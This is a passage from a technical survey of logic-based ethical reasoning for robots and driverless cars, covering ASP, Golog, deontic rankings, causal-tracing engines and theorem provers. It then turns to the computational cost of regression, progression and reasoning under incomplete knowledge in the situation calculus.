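Going straight would then score 2 and looking before going straight would score 1, although the same pedestrian dies either way. The program would recommend looking first, which is good advice, but only because looking leaves fewer situations to add up.

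Principles that compare plans need more than ordinary rules, because a rule inside one answer set can't refer to another. Optimization is enough for "the greatest good", but the "no new harm" principle allows harms that every plan leads to. One solution is to run the solver twice. The first run computes what all the answer sets have in common, including the unavoidable harms, and the second rejects any plan that causes any other harm.

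A program can encode duties as hard constraints, but two conflicting duties would then leave no answer set. A weak constraint avoids this by penalizing answer sets that violate it instead of eliminating them. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses such penalties to encode and resolve several well-known puzzles about obligation.

Pagnucco and colleagues applied their approach to scenarios with driverless cars and social robots, and call what they built an "implementation framework". They give no running times in the abstract. Times for dilemmas of this size would be little help anyway in estimating how long the reasoning would take for a robot with forty objects in front of it.

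### Searching the choices in a Golog program

In ASP, the solver can combine actions in any way the rules don't forbid. In Golog, a robot programming language from the 1990s, the programmer writes most of the behaviour and leaves certain choices open. An interpreter then looks for choices that let the program run to the end.

The language gets its meaning from the situation calculus. Do(δ, s, s′) is true if some successful run of the program δ leads from situation s to situation s′. Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, work with five of Golog's constructs:

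| Program δ | Do(δ, s, s′) is true if |
|---|---|
| a (an action) | s′ = do(a, s) |
| φ? (a test) | φ is true in s, and s′ = s |
| δ₁ ; δ₂ (a sequence) | δ₁ leads from s to some s″, and δ₂ leads from s″ to s′ |
| δ₁ + δ₂ (a choice of branch) | δ₁ or δ₂ leads from s to s′ |
| πx.δ (a choice of object) | for some x, δ leads from s to s′ |

Suppose a vase and a metal spoon are both dirty, and the robot has to move one of them to the sink:

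πx.(Dirty(x)? ; pickup(x) ; (drop(x) + putdown(x)) ; ¬Broken(x)?)

A typical interpreter works from left to right and returns to the most recent open choice when a test fails. Here it picks the vase, confirms that it is dirty, and adds pickup(vase) to the history. It then tries the left branch, drop(vase). The successor state axiom for Broken implies that the vase is broken after this action, so the final test fails. The interpreter goes back and tries putdown(vase) instead, which leaves the vase intact, so the test passes. It returns [pickup(vase), putdown(vase)] without trying the spoon.

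All of this has to happen before the robot moves, because it can't undo dropping a vase. The search is small because the program admits only four sequences. But the programmer also decides which options reach the ethical test. Without the putdown branch, the interpreter would give up on the vase and drop the spoon.

The interpreter stops at the first run that succeeds, even if a later one would have been better. That is fine for a principle that only forbids breakages, but a principle that compares plans also needs a ranking, which Claßen and Delgrande derive from obligations.

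### Moving the vase gently

Their main example is a classic puzzle from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. They also mention a household version, in which a robot should leave a precious vase alone, but if it must move the vase, it should do so gently.

Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction if a robot breaks a ban on moving a vase and a second rule says that any move must be gentle. Suppose the robot moves the vase. It then ought to move it gently. Moving the vase gently implies moving it, and in this logic whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. The robot therefore ought to move the vase, which contradicts the ban.

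Claßen and Delgrande instead write each obligation as a rule δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to δ ought to do γ. With m for moving the vase, g for moving it gently and ⊤ for any action at all, the two rules are:

⊤ ⇒ not m

m ⇒ g

The ranking comes from applying the rules in rounds. Actions that comply with both rules leave the vase alone and get rank 0. The next round keeps only the rules whose conditions can't arise under full compliance. A robot that obeys both rules never moves the vase, so this round keeps m ⇒ g and removes the general ban. Moving the vase gently complies with m ⇒ g and gets rank 1, while moving it roughly violates both rules and gets rank 2.

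So far, a planner would need a special component to work out these ranks. Claßen and Delgrande remove that need by compiling the ranks into the action theory as two numerical fluents:

ideal(S0) = 0

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

Here bad(a, s) is 0 if action a leaves the vase alone, 1 if a moves it gently and 2 if a moves it in any other way. The paper proves that ideal(s) always equals the total rank under the original definition. A planner can treat ideal as another quantity to keep low, like fuel consumption. Existing planners, including those that use PDDL (the standard input language for planning problems), can therefore take the obligations into account without any deontic logic.

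Adding up the ranks has the odd effect of making a planner that needs the vase out of the way prefer one rough shove, which totals 2, to three gentle moves, which total 3. The total also never goes down, which fits the paper's position that a bad act cannot be undone.

The method can also handle the order of actions, using extra fluents that record what the agent has just done. In another classic puzzle, an agent ought to help its neighbours, and ought to tell them beforehand if it is coming but not otherwise. Telling them and then helping gets rank 0, while telling them and not turning up gets rank 2. Every sequence that starts without telling them gets rank 1, so helping unannounced ranks no better than saying nothing and staying at home.

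The correctness proof assumes that the ranking is the same in every situation. This holds whenever the rules mention no fluents, but "close the door gently if the baby is asleep" mentions one. Claßen and Delgrande also acknowledge an unwanted result. From the rules that one should not eat with one's hands, except when eating pizza, their system derives that one generally ought not to eat pizza. They attribute this to the ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal rather than what is right. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no implementation or running times.

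### Engines that trace causes

The ASP program for the car makes the pedestrian's death a direct effect of going straight. Sarmiento and colleagues object to this shortcut, which they find in several trolley-problem encodings, including a 2020 one from the group behind the sensing car. If a program makes a death the immediate effect of pulling a railway lever, it can't distinguish pulling the lever from shooting someone. Comparing the world before and after the action causes a different error. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley is diverted, this method attributes that death to whoever pulled the lever.

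To avoid both errors, an engine has to model how the trolley moves as well as what the lever does. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) does this in ASP using the event calculus, a logic in which events happen at numbered times and start or end fluents. The paper adds automatic events, which occur without any decision by the agent as soon as their preconditions hold. For example, pulling the lever only puts the trolley on the side track. Automatic events then move it from one section of track to the next and crash it into anyone standing there.

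The engine can then follow a chain from an action to the fluents it starts, to the events those fluents make possible, and so on. It also looks for chains that an action interrupted, because if the action saved five people by preventing a crash, that crash isn't in the record of events.

Berreby and colleagues use these chains to apply the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with both good and bad effects only if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is at least equivalent to the bad. In the program, the agent can save five people by either switching the train to a track with one person on it or pushing an onlooker into its path. A constraint rejects impermissible actions, leaving one answer set, in which the agent pulls the switch. This answer set lists every movement of the train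 up to the fatal crash at time 4, along with the crash that the switch prevented, so a person can check how the program reached its verdict.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia later split the engine into four modules, for what happens, what causes what, which outcomes are good and which actions are right, in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017). They test eight principles on the case of a doctor choosing between three treatments. Each statement is labelled with the simulation it belongs to, so one answer set can contain all three treatments and the rules can compare them directly.

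| Out of 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the thirty patients it kills. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, the doctrine of double effect only Beta, and the principle of choosing the least bad worst outcome only Alpha. A ban on killing permits none of them. These verdicts depend on defining good outcomes as those that display helpfulness. If respect for a right to life replaces helpfulness in that definition, act utilitarianism permits Alpha instead of Gamma. Under the paper's rules, every patient whose right to life remains intact then counts as a good result, including the 65 whom Alpha leaves as ill as before.

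The printed code also contains a naming error. The rule for disproportionate harm under double effect refers to a principle called `benefitsCosts`, but the listing defines that principle as `benCosts`. A solver would still run the program, but the condition would never apply, so Alpha would pass the test despite killing more patients than it cures. Alpha is forbidden in the published results, so the downloadable version presumably uses matching names.

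In 2018 Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia added questions about how things might have gone otherwise, such as whether anything else could have led to the outcome and whether it was avoidable. Cases with more than one sufficient cause are particularly awkward. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same moment. Either discharge alone would cut off a village's drinking water. Under the obvious test, a factory is a cause only if the village would still have had water without that factory's discharge. Neither factory counts as a cause, because the other's waste would still have cut off the water.

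Their engine instead uses a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Both factories now count as causes. If one discharges its waste hours earlier and cuts off the water by itself, only that one counts. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP program derives exactly the causes their definition specifies. The proof covers the translation into ASP, but whether the definition captures what people mean by a cause is still debatable.

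### Checking a given model, or proving a verdict

The HERA library (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, starts from a much smaller description. *Toward a logical theory of fairness and bias* mentions it as a way to implement several kinds of moral theory. The user lists the options, the possible consequences, their utilities, the agent's intentions, and equations for what causes what. For the car, one equation would specify that the pedestrian dies if the car goes straight, and another that two people die if it swerves and the side road is occupied. HERA solves the equations for each option and checks whether the principle's formula is true of the result.

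This requires far less computation than searching through sequences of actions. But HERA can't recommend that the car look first unless the user has already listed that option. According to Limarga and colleagues, a 2020 follow-up by Lindner and others breaks complicated principles, such as Asimov's laws and double effect, into simpler ones and evaluates them mainly by their time and space complexity.

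Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a theorem prover because they consider logic programming too weak to express knowledge and intention. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, "Moe" can replace "the owner of the knife", which implies that the detective both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Their language has operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation that block this substitution. Their prover, ShadowProver, alternates between two steps. It replaces statements containing these operators with simple placeholders and calls an ordinary first-order prover, then applies the rules for the operators themselves.

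To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, their reasoner deletes every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If someone pushes a man in front of a trolley, deleting the man leaves nothing to stop it. If someone diverts the trolley to a side track, it leaves the main track whether or not anyone is standing on the side track. They say the definition is far from perfect.

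They report running times for two such trolley scenarios, each with fewer than forty formulas:

| Step | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Checking prohibitions and intentions | 0.57 s for both scenarios together | |

Running all the steps in sequence for diverting the trolley would take between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 30 to 40 metres in that time. Proving that an action does not use harm as a means took about nine times as long as proving that one does, probably because a single pair of effects is enough to prove that it does, whereas ruling it out requires checking every pair.

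First-order logic is undecidable, so no prover can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and hope that libraries of common proof patterns will help. The problem is dangerous in ethical reasoning because their conditions count an action as not forbidden if the prohibition doesn't follow from the premises. When a prover runs out of time without proving the prohibition, a proof may still exist, but a carelessly written program could treat the action as permitted.

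*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) tests planning on automatically generated action theories with up to twenty decisions, running each case three times. It counts timeouts and memory failures separately from runs that find a plan and runs that prove there is none, and gives a median time only if every run in the group finished. The same reporting practice would help in evaluating ethical reasoners. An ethical reasoner should also make this distinction in operation, since the system needs different fallbacks when no plan is permissible and when the reasoner has not reached an answer.

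| | Event calculus and causes in ASP | HERA | Theorem proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | events, their preconditions and effects, values or rights | options, consequences, causal equations, utilities, intentions | axioms, utilities, obligations, intentions, a time horizon |
| Output | permissible actions, with the full course of events | a verdict on each listed option | whether one action satisfies each condition |
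| Explanation | the causal chain from action to outcome | the parts of the principle that hold or fail | proofs of the statements that follow from the axioms |
| Code | downloadable | Python library | prover in Java and Common Lisp, with the axioms for both scenarios |
| Reported performance | worked examples and correctness proofs | complexity analysis | 0.055 to 1.116 seconds per step |

These differences make it impossible to say which engine is fastest, but fairly clear what each is good for. An engine that traces causes suits a designer who has to explain afterwards why someone got hurt. HERA suits a system that already has a short list of options. A theorem prover is the natural choice when the verdict depends on what somebody knew or intended.

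Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose adding their test as a layer on top of other systems, including neural networks. The underlying system would have to report at least its intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it. They consider a complete black box impossible to verify. Asking it to state its intentions would work only if its reports were honest.

### Programs drafted by language models

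Somebody has to write the premises for each of these engines. A language model can produce a first draft, as in *Principles2Plan*. Accuracy measurements for ethical rules in particular are hard to find, and it isn't obvious what a test should measure. A draft can run without errors and return plausible plans while encoding the wrong principle.

The car provides an example. Suppose that a model, or a tired programmer, writes the last line of the program like this:

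`#minimize { 1,I : world(W), dead(W,D), I = 1..D }.`

The only change is that `world(W)` replaces `k(W,2)`, so the program now ranks plans by all the situations the car considered possible at the start, including those it has since ruled out. With two people in the side road, it still produces the same four answer sets, with the same scores and the same two winners, so a reviewer who tested only this case would approve the draft. But with an empty side road, looking and then swerving now scores 2 instead of 0, and the car drives into the pedestrian after confirming that it could swerve safely.

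A useful accuracy test would therefore run each draft on several versions of a scenario, chosen so that changing one morally relevant fact should change the verdict. It would also compare the full set of plans the draft permits with the correct set, because two programs can return the same first plan but differ on the rest. Someone has to work out the correct verdicts by hand, which is feasible for a car with four plans but much harder for a household robot with thousands.

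## The cost of predicting what actions will change

Any engine that applies an ethical principle first has to predict what each plan will change. To apply harm avoidance to fifteen plans and ten harms, it must answer up to 150 questions of the form "is this sentence true after these actions?" These are called projection questions, and the computation each one takes depends mostly on how expressive the axioms are and how incomplete the robot's information is.

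Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer every such question in unrestricted first-order logic. If there is no limit on the number of objects, a set of axioms can describe a running computer program, with some objects standing for moments in the run and others for cells of memory. The axioms then entail "the program stops" exactly when the program does stop. An algorithm that could always decide what follows from a set of axioms could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing had shown no algorithm can do. A prover that searches systematically will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

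*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm et al., 2023) lists the usual compromises. A practical system may use a restricted language, an incomplete procedure that misses some true conclusions, or an unsound one that derives some false ones. In an ethical reasoner, an unsound procedure may "prove" that a harmful plan is harmless. An incomplete procedure, like a prover that runs out of time, may fail to prove that a plan is harmful, which is dangerous if the robot treats the missing proof as permission. If the robot instead acts only on plans it can prove harmless, it will refuse some safe ones. A restricted language keeps the answers correct, but the designer can't express every relevant fact in it.

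### Regression on two actions

Regression answers a question about the future by rewriting it, one action at a time, into a question about the initial situation. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, use a robot with a single gripper that can quench a block, cooling it so quickly that it becomes harder but also fragile. Two of their successor state axioms are:

Fragile(b, do(a, s)) ≡ a = quench(b) ∨ Fragile(b, s)

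Broken(b, do(a, s)) ≡ (Fragile(b, s) ∧ a = drop(b)) ∨ Broken(b, s)

Suppose that the robot is holding block B and the plan is to quench it and then drop it. The question is whether B ends up broken:

Broken(B, do(drop(B), do(quench(B), S0)))

The last action goes first. With s′ short for do(quench(B), S0), the axiom for Broken turns the question into

(Fragile(B, s′) ∧ drop(B) = drop(B)) ∨ Broken(B, s′)

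The equation is trivially true, which leaves Fragile(B, s′) ∨ Broken(B, s′). This means B is broken after the drop if it was fragile or already broken just before. The second step removes quench(B) by using the axiom for Fragile to replace Fragile(B, s′) with quench(B) = quench(B) ∨ Fragile(B, S0), which is true whatever S0 is like. The whole formula is therefore true, so the block breaks in every case.

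If the robot instead drops B first and then quenches it, B survives. The first rewriting step produces the equation quench(B) = drop(B), which is false because actions with different names are different actions. The only remaining question is whether B was broken before the quenching. Regressing that through the drop gives Fragile(B, S0) ∨ Broken(B, S0), which is false because no block in the example is fragile or broken at the start.

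The reasoner checks legality in the same way. Dropping B requires holding it, and quenching doesn't change what the robot holds, so the first plan is legal if the robot holds B in S0.

Reiter proved that the rewriting preserves the answer. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) states that the action theory entails the original sentence if and only if the initial facts, together with the unique names for actions, entail the regressed one. Regression removes the actions from the problem, but the problem remains undecidable because the regressed sentence is still a first-order question about S0. *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (2024) adds that the method requires every situation in the question to consist of a definite list of actions performed from S0 onwards, which excludes questions such as "will B ever break?"

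The regressed formula doesn't depend on the state in which the robot later evaluates it, so the robot can compute it once and keep checking it as the world changes. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) illustrates this with robot football. Regressing "ball in goal" through driving to the goal gives "have ball". Regressing that through a turn gives "distance to ball under 10 cm", if the robot's grippers are long enough to hold the ball while it turns. A robot that checks this distance many times a second detects that its plan has failed as soon as the ball rolls away. An ethical reasoner could likewise monitor the conditions under which a plan is harmless, without repeating the projection.

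### When the formula doubles

The block example got shorter at each step, but a formula can also grow. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, provided that the wireless link between them is working:

Lit(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = press ∧ Linked(s) ∧ ¬Lit(s)) ∨ (Lit(s) ∧ ¬(a = press ∧ Linked(s)))

Lit appears twice on the right-hand side. When the reasoner regresses Lit through one press, it gets two copies of Lit for the situation before the press. Each copy becomes two at the next step, so n presses give 2ⁿ copies. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576 copies, and for n = 40 about 1.1 trillion, even though the answer depends on only two facts about S0.

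This is the worst case, and the reasoner can avoid much of it by simplifying the formula after every step. For example, if the robot fetches a cup instead of pressing the button, the equation a = press is false, so the first half of the axiom disappears and the second half shrinks to a single Lit(s). Each irrelevant action therefore requires one substitution and adds nothing to the formula.

The formula also stays small when an action's effects don't depend on circumstances. Many planners describe an action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In this setting, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) treats the goal as a set of facts. The goal can be regressed through an action only if the action adds at least one of those facts and deletes none. The planner then removes the facts the action adds and inserts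 the action's preconditions. For example, regressing "vase on shelf" through placing the vase there gives "holding the vase" and "next to the shelf". The set can never contain more facts than the domain has, however long the plan is.

Where an axiom really does branch, the reasoner can avoid most of the copying by giving each intermediate result a name. Let L₀ stand for Lit(S0), K for the state of the link, and L₁ to L₂₀ for whether the lamp is lit after each press:

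L₁ ≡ (K ∧ ¬L₀) ∨ (L₀ ∧ ¬K)

L₂ ≡ (K ∧ ¬L₁) ∨ (L₁ ∧ ¬K)

and so on up to L₂₀. Twenty short definitions now replace a formula with over a million copies of Lit(S0). If the robot knows L₀ and K, it can work out the rest in order almost instantly. If it doesn't, a SAT solver can take the definitions as they are. The solver may still need exponential time on a difficult question, but at least the question now fits in memory.

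### Updating the description instead

Progression works forwards. After each action, the reasoner updates its description of the world and treats the result as the new initial situation. *Forgetting and Progression* (Soutchanski, 2025) divides the update into two steps: forget the facts that the action may have changed, then add their new values. A robot that knows every relevant fact can do this by editing a list. When it picks up the vase, it deletes "vase on table" and inserts "holding the vase".

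Forgetting is harder when the description is incomplete, because one fact may carry information about others. To forget a fact p, the reasoner writes two versions of the description, one with p replaced by "true" and one with p replaced by "false", and joins them with "or". If the robot knows only that the vase or the bowl is cracked, forgetting whether the vase is cracked leaves it knowing nothing about either.

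*On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2009) works through an update in which a robot moves block A from block B onto block C. The fluents record which block is on which, which blocks are clear (have nothing on top of them), and whether a block's height is an even number. The move can change only five facts: whether B is clear, whether C is clear, whether A is on B, whether A is on C, and whether A's height is even. Forgetting these facts could take 2⁵ = 32 versions of the old description, one for each combination of truth values. The initial facts settle four of the five, so only two versions remain. The reasoner then adds the new values, including that A's height is now even exactly if C's is odd.

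The description also gets longer. Before the move, the robot knew that every clear block had an even height. Afterwards, the rule has to cover C, which is no longer clear, and every clear block except A and B. The reasoner can still work out that C's height is even and A's is therefore odd, but each further move can add more exceptions.

Liu and Lakemeyer call an action local-effect if it changes only facts about the objects it names. They prove that progression for these actions always has a first-order form that a program can compute. Driving a delivery van is not local-effect, because it changes the location of every parcel inside without naming any of them.

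Actions with wider effects can make first-order logic inadequate. Suppose a robot knows that every corridor in a building joins a room with its lamp on to a room with its lamp off, and then a power cut turns all the lamps off. The robot no longer knows where the lit rooms were, but it should still know that the floor plan allows such an arrangement of lamps. This rules out any circuit through an odd number of corridors, because the lamps would have to alternate all the way round. If the number of rooms has no limit, no single first-order sentence can express this constraint. The robot would need an infinite list of sentences ruling out circuits of three corridors, five, seven and so on. Second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets and relations, can express it in one sentence: there is a set of rooms such that every corridor joins a room inside the set to a room outside it.

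Fangzhen Lin and Ray Reiter proved in 1997 that a second-order sentence of this kind always suffices. It states that the fluents could have had earlier values that fit the old description and that the action would have changed into the present ones. They also proved that second-order logic is sometimes unavoidable, and considered a simpler definition that keeps only first-order sentences. Vassos and Levesque (2013) took up their conjecture about this definition in *How to progress a database III* and showed that even an infinite set of first-order sentences can be too weak, so the robot may lose conclusions about the future that its original axioms supported.

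Fortunately, common actions often avoid the problem. Moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it, but it doesn't change what is inside. Liu and Lakemeyer call actions with this kind of structure normal, and show that progression stays first-order for them if the initial description mentions the widely affected fluents only in simple if-then sentences. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, add bounds on the size of the result:

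| Type of action | Size of the new description |
|---|---|
| Local-effect: changes only facts about the objects it names | linear in the size of the old theory |
| Normal: wider effects, which depend only on locally changed fluents | at most quadratic |
| Acyclic: wider effects may depend on one another, but never in a circle | linear, with a factor that doubles for each link in the longest chain of dependencies |

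These bounds hold for one action and a fixed vocabulary. "Linear" leaves out a factor of up to 2ᵐ, where m is the number of facts the action can change, and this factor applies again at each step. Liu and Lakemeyer give the bound after l local-effect actions as 2ˡᵐ times the size of the original theory. With m = 5, as in the block example, four moves can enlarge the theory by a factor of 2²⁰ (1,048,576), the same as twenty presses of the button. The growth is far smaller if the robot knows most of the facts it is about to change, because few of the combinations are consistent with what it knows.

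### A robot that has run for hours

A household robot that acts every ten seconds has a history of 2,880 actions after eight hours. To answer a question about the present by regression, it has to rewrite the question 2,880 times, once for each action. Even if the formula never grows, 150 such questions take 432,000 rewriting steps, and twice as many after sixteen hours. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) calls regression impractical when there are many queries, because the robot has to regress each one separately. Liu and Lakemeyer call regression "unmanageable" for a robot that operates for a long time.

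With progression, the robot updates its description of the world once after each action, often while it is moving anyway, and uses the result to answer all later questions. This works only if the robot can compute the update quickly and the new description stays small and still allows quick answers. Liu and Lakemeyer list these three requirements and say they are not easy to satisfy.

A robot can also use both methods. It progresses its description through everything it has done and regresses each candidate plan to the present, so a question about an eight-action plan takes eight rewriting steps however long the robot has been running. This is probably the best arrangement for ethical reasoning, which involves many questions about short plans.

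Progression discards the past, which matters for principles about conduct. Once the robot has repaired the vase, the updated description may not show that the robot broke it. The designer has to decide in advance which parts of the history are morally relevant and add fluents that record them, as Claßen and Delgrande do with their running total of violations.

### What each restriction gives up

Neither method guarantees that the robot can answer the remaining question. To guarantee an answer, the designer has to restrict what the description can contain, what the reasoner can conclude, or both.

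| Restriction | What it buys | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge of finitely many objects | the reasoner can check a regressed question like a database query | unknown facts and unlisted objects |
| Proper knowledge base: each basic fact is true, false or unknown | fast evaluation | "either A or B", and some conclusions that need separate cases |
| Proper⁺ knowledge base: "either A or B" allowed | polynomial time for certain questions | "some object" without a name for it, and speed on other questions |
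| Limited belief | an answer in finite time | conclusions that take more effort than the limit allows |
| Two-variable logic | decidability | sentences that need three variables |
| Universal sentences with named objects | decidability | "some object" without a name for it |
| Bounded action theory | decidable questions about the whole future, with infinitely many objects | situations with more facts than the bound |

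Complete knowledge over a finite domain is the simplest restriction. To check "every cup on the table is intact", the reasoner checks each cup in turn. With forty objects, a sentence about all combinations of three takes 64,000 checks, which is easy for a modern processor. But a description that lists everybody in the building cannot account for a visitor the robot has not noticed. The designer can also close only part of the domain. Khan and Soutchanski list all three intersections in their driverless-car example but leave the number of cars open because it may be unknown, so the domain is no longer finite.

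A proper knowledge base allows facts to be unknown. A quick evaluation works upwards from the basic facts, so if it is unknown whether a window is open, "the window is open" and "the window is closed" both come out as unknown. "The window is open or closed" also comes out as unknown, although it is certainly true. Suppose a robot is planning to run a gas heater, and the fumes will escape through the window if it is open and through a vent that opens automatically if it is not. The plan is safe either way, but the reasoner has to check the two cases separately to establish this.

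Limited belief limits how much of that reasoning a system does. In one common version, the designer sets a level, which is the number of times the reasoner may split a question into cases. At level 0 it draws only immediate conclusions, at level 1 it can recognize that the heater is safe, and at each further level it finds more conclusions but takes longer. Claßen and Liu describe Lakemeyer and Levesque's 2014 version, for the situation calculus with knowledge, as decidable but incomplete. Choosing the level is an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because the level determines how thoroughly the robot checks for harm before it stops.

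Restricting the form of sentences preserves every conclusion but limits which premises a designer can write. With two variables, a designer can write "every cup on a tray is fragile" but not "whatever is inside something is also inside anything that contains it", which relates three objects at once. Universal sentences can't express "somebody is in the burning room" unless the designer introduces a name for that person. Claßen and Liu prove that progression through local-effect, normal or acyclic actions keeps a theory in the same fragment, so entailment remains decidable after any number of these actions. Deciding it may take a long time, because entailment in both fragments is co-NEXPTIME-complete, and the known algorithms for such problems need at least exponential time in the worst case.

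Bounded action theories, described in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015), allow infinitely many objects but limit how many facts each fluent can hold at once. The paper gives the example of a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. Infinitely many different items can pass through over time, but no more than k + 1 are ever present at once. The reasoner can treat two situations as the same if they differ only in which items occupy the places. This reduces infinitely many situations to a finite number of patterns, which a program can search.

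With this method a program can decide questions that regression can't handle, such as whether a robot can ever reach a situation where the fire exit is blocked. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any EXPTIME-complete problem, which is believed but unproved for NP-complete problems. A designer would therefore run such checks before deployment and not during an emergency.

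A theory that isn't naturally bounded can be made bounded by blocking any action that would exceed the limit, or by letting facts expire after a number of steps. Both methods are awkward in ethics. A rescue robot that can keep records of only fifty casualties would either fail to record the fifty-first or forget an earlier one, even though the missing person needs help as much as before.

### The cost of not knowing

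The tests for knowledge in the sensing car example involved two accessible situations. In general, a robot that doesn't know n independent yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ accessible situations. With twenty doors that may or may not be locked, there are 1,048,576. A reliable check of one door halves that to 524,288, and checking all twenty leaves one.

A logical description doesn't have to list these situations. If the robot knows nothing about the doors, its description contains no sentences about them and is consistent with all 1,048,576 cases. Leaving facts unknown therefore takes little memory, and it requires a lot of computation only when the answer to a question depends on how those facts combine. For example, whether the robot can leave through door 3 depends only on that door, but whether every room still has a way out may depend on all twenty.

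Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended regression to questions about knowledge, so that a reasoner can predict what a robot will know after looking without going through the accessible situations one at a time. In the form given by van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima (2008), in *An Optimal Method for Reasoning about Actions*, the agent knows φ after action a if one of two conditions holds:

- the sensor for a gives a positive reading, and the agent already knows that if the reading is positive, φ will be true after a;
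- the sensor gives a negative reading, and the agent already knows that if the reading is negative, φ will be true after a.

Take the car that is about to look into the side road. Let Occ mean that someone is in it, so that the sensor gives a positive reading exactly when Occ is true. The question is whether the car will know that the road is empty after looking. Since looking doesn't change whether anyone is there, the rule gives

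(Occ ∧ Know(Occ → ¬Occ)) ∨ (¬Occ ∧ Know(¬Occ → ¬Occ))

The sentence Occ → ¬Occ is equivalent to ¬Occ, so the first half requires the road to be occupied while the car knows that it is empty. That is impossible, because whatever the car knows is true. In the second half, the car trivially knows that if the road is empty, it is empty, so only ¬Occ remains. The car will therefore know that the road is empty if and only if it is empty, as it should with a working sensor.

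The rule contains φ twice, so each look can double the formula, and twenty looks can again produce a million copies. An action with no sensor doesn't cause this doubling, because its reading is always positive by convention and the second half of the rule drops out. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues avoid the doubling by translating the theory into a logic of public announcements, in which an observation removes possibilities. They then use a decision procedure that doesn't write out the regressed formula. For one agent, satisfiability is then in NP, the same class as for ordinary true-or-false formulas, so predicting knowledge need not be harder in the worst case than predicting facts. For several agents it takes polynomial space, and it takes exponential time with common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

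Their result covers only fluents without arguments, so the designer has to write a separate fluent for each door. It also assumes that agents learn from an observation that something is true. Scherl and Levesque's sensing is more general because the agent learns whether something is true, and the designer doesn't know the outcome in advance.

A less computationally demanding approach is to store each fact as true, false or unknown. Twenty doors then need twenty entries, however many combinations are possible. *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* uses these three values to regress through sensing actions, working on states instead of formulas. However, the robot loses connections between facts. Suppose it hears a cry and knows that someone is injured in the kitchen or the hall. The table lists "injured person in the kitchen" and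 "injured person in the hall" as unknown, but cannot record that one of them is true. If the robot's duties depend on what it knows, as in the framework of Pagnucco and colleagues, it may never recognize a duty to search the two rooms. The approximation never leads the robot to treat an unknown fact as known, but losing knowledge is safe only under principles that restrain the robot when it is ignorant.

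Most of these methods assume that the robot notices every action. Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, notes that standard accounts require each agent to know how many actions have occurred, because regression removes them one by one. In a home, other people act while the robot is in another room, so it can't tell how many actions have occurred. Kelly adds an operator that works out what must be true now for a sentence to stay true whatever hidden actions follow. If a robot left a vase on a table and a child has since been in the room, the robot could use this operator to recognize that it no longer knows the vase is intact. It may still know this if it locked the vase in a cabinet and kept the key.

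### Fixing the objects and the horizon

An ASP solver avoids general first-order proof because the designer fixes the objects and the number of time steps before the solver runs. After grounding, every statement is either true or false, and the solver has only finitely many combinations to search. This makes the problem decidable, though the size of the ground program may be an obstacle.

The number of instances of a rule is at most the product of the numbers of values its variables can take. The following lines let a robot make one move at each of 20 steps, between any two of 50 places:

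```
place(1..50).  time(1..20).
{ move(P,Q,T) : place(P), place(Q) } = 1 :- time(T).
```

This produces 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 possible moves, or 49,000 if the designer excludes moves from a place to itself. If the robot can also carry any one of ten objects on each move, the 50,000 becomes 500,000. The total grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the number of places.

A different encoding can remove most of these instances. The robot is in only one place at a time, so the program doesn't need to mention where a move starts:

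```
{ moveTo(Q,T) : place(Q) } = 1 :- time(T).
```

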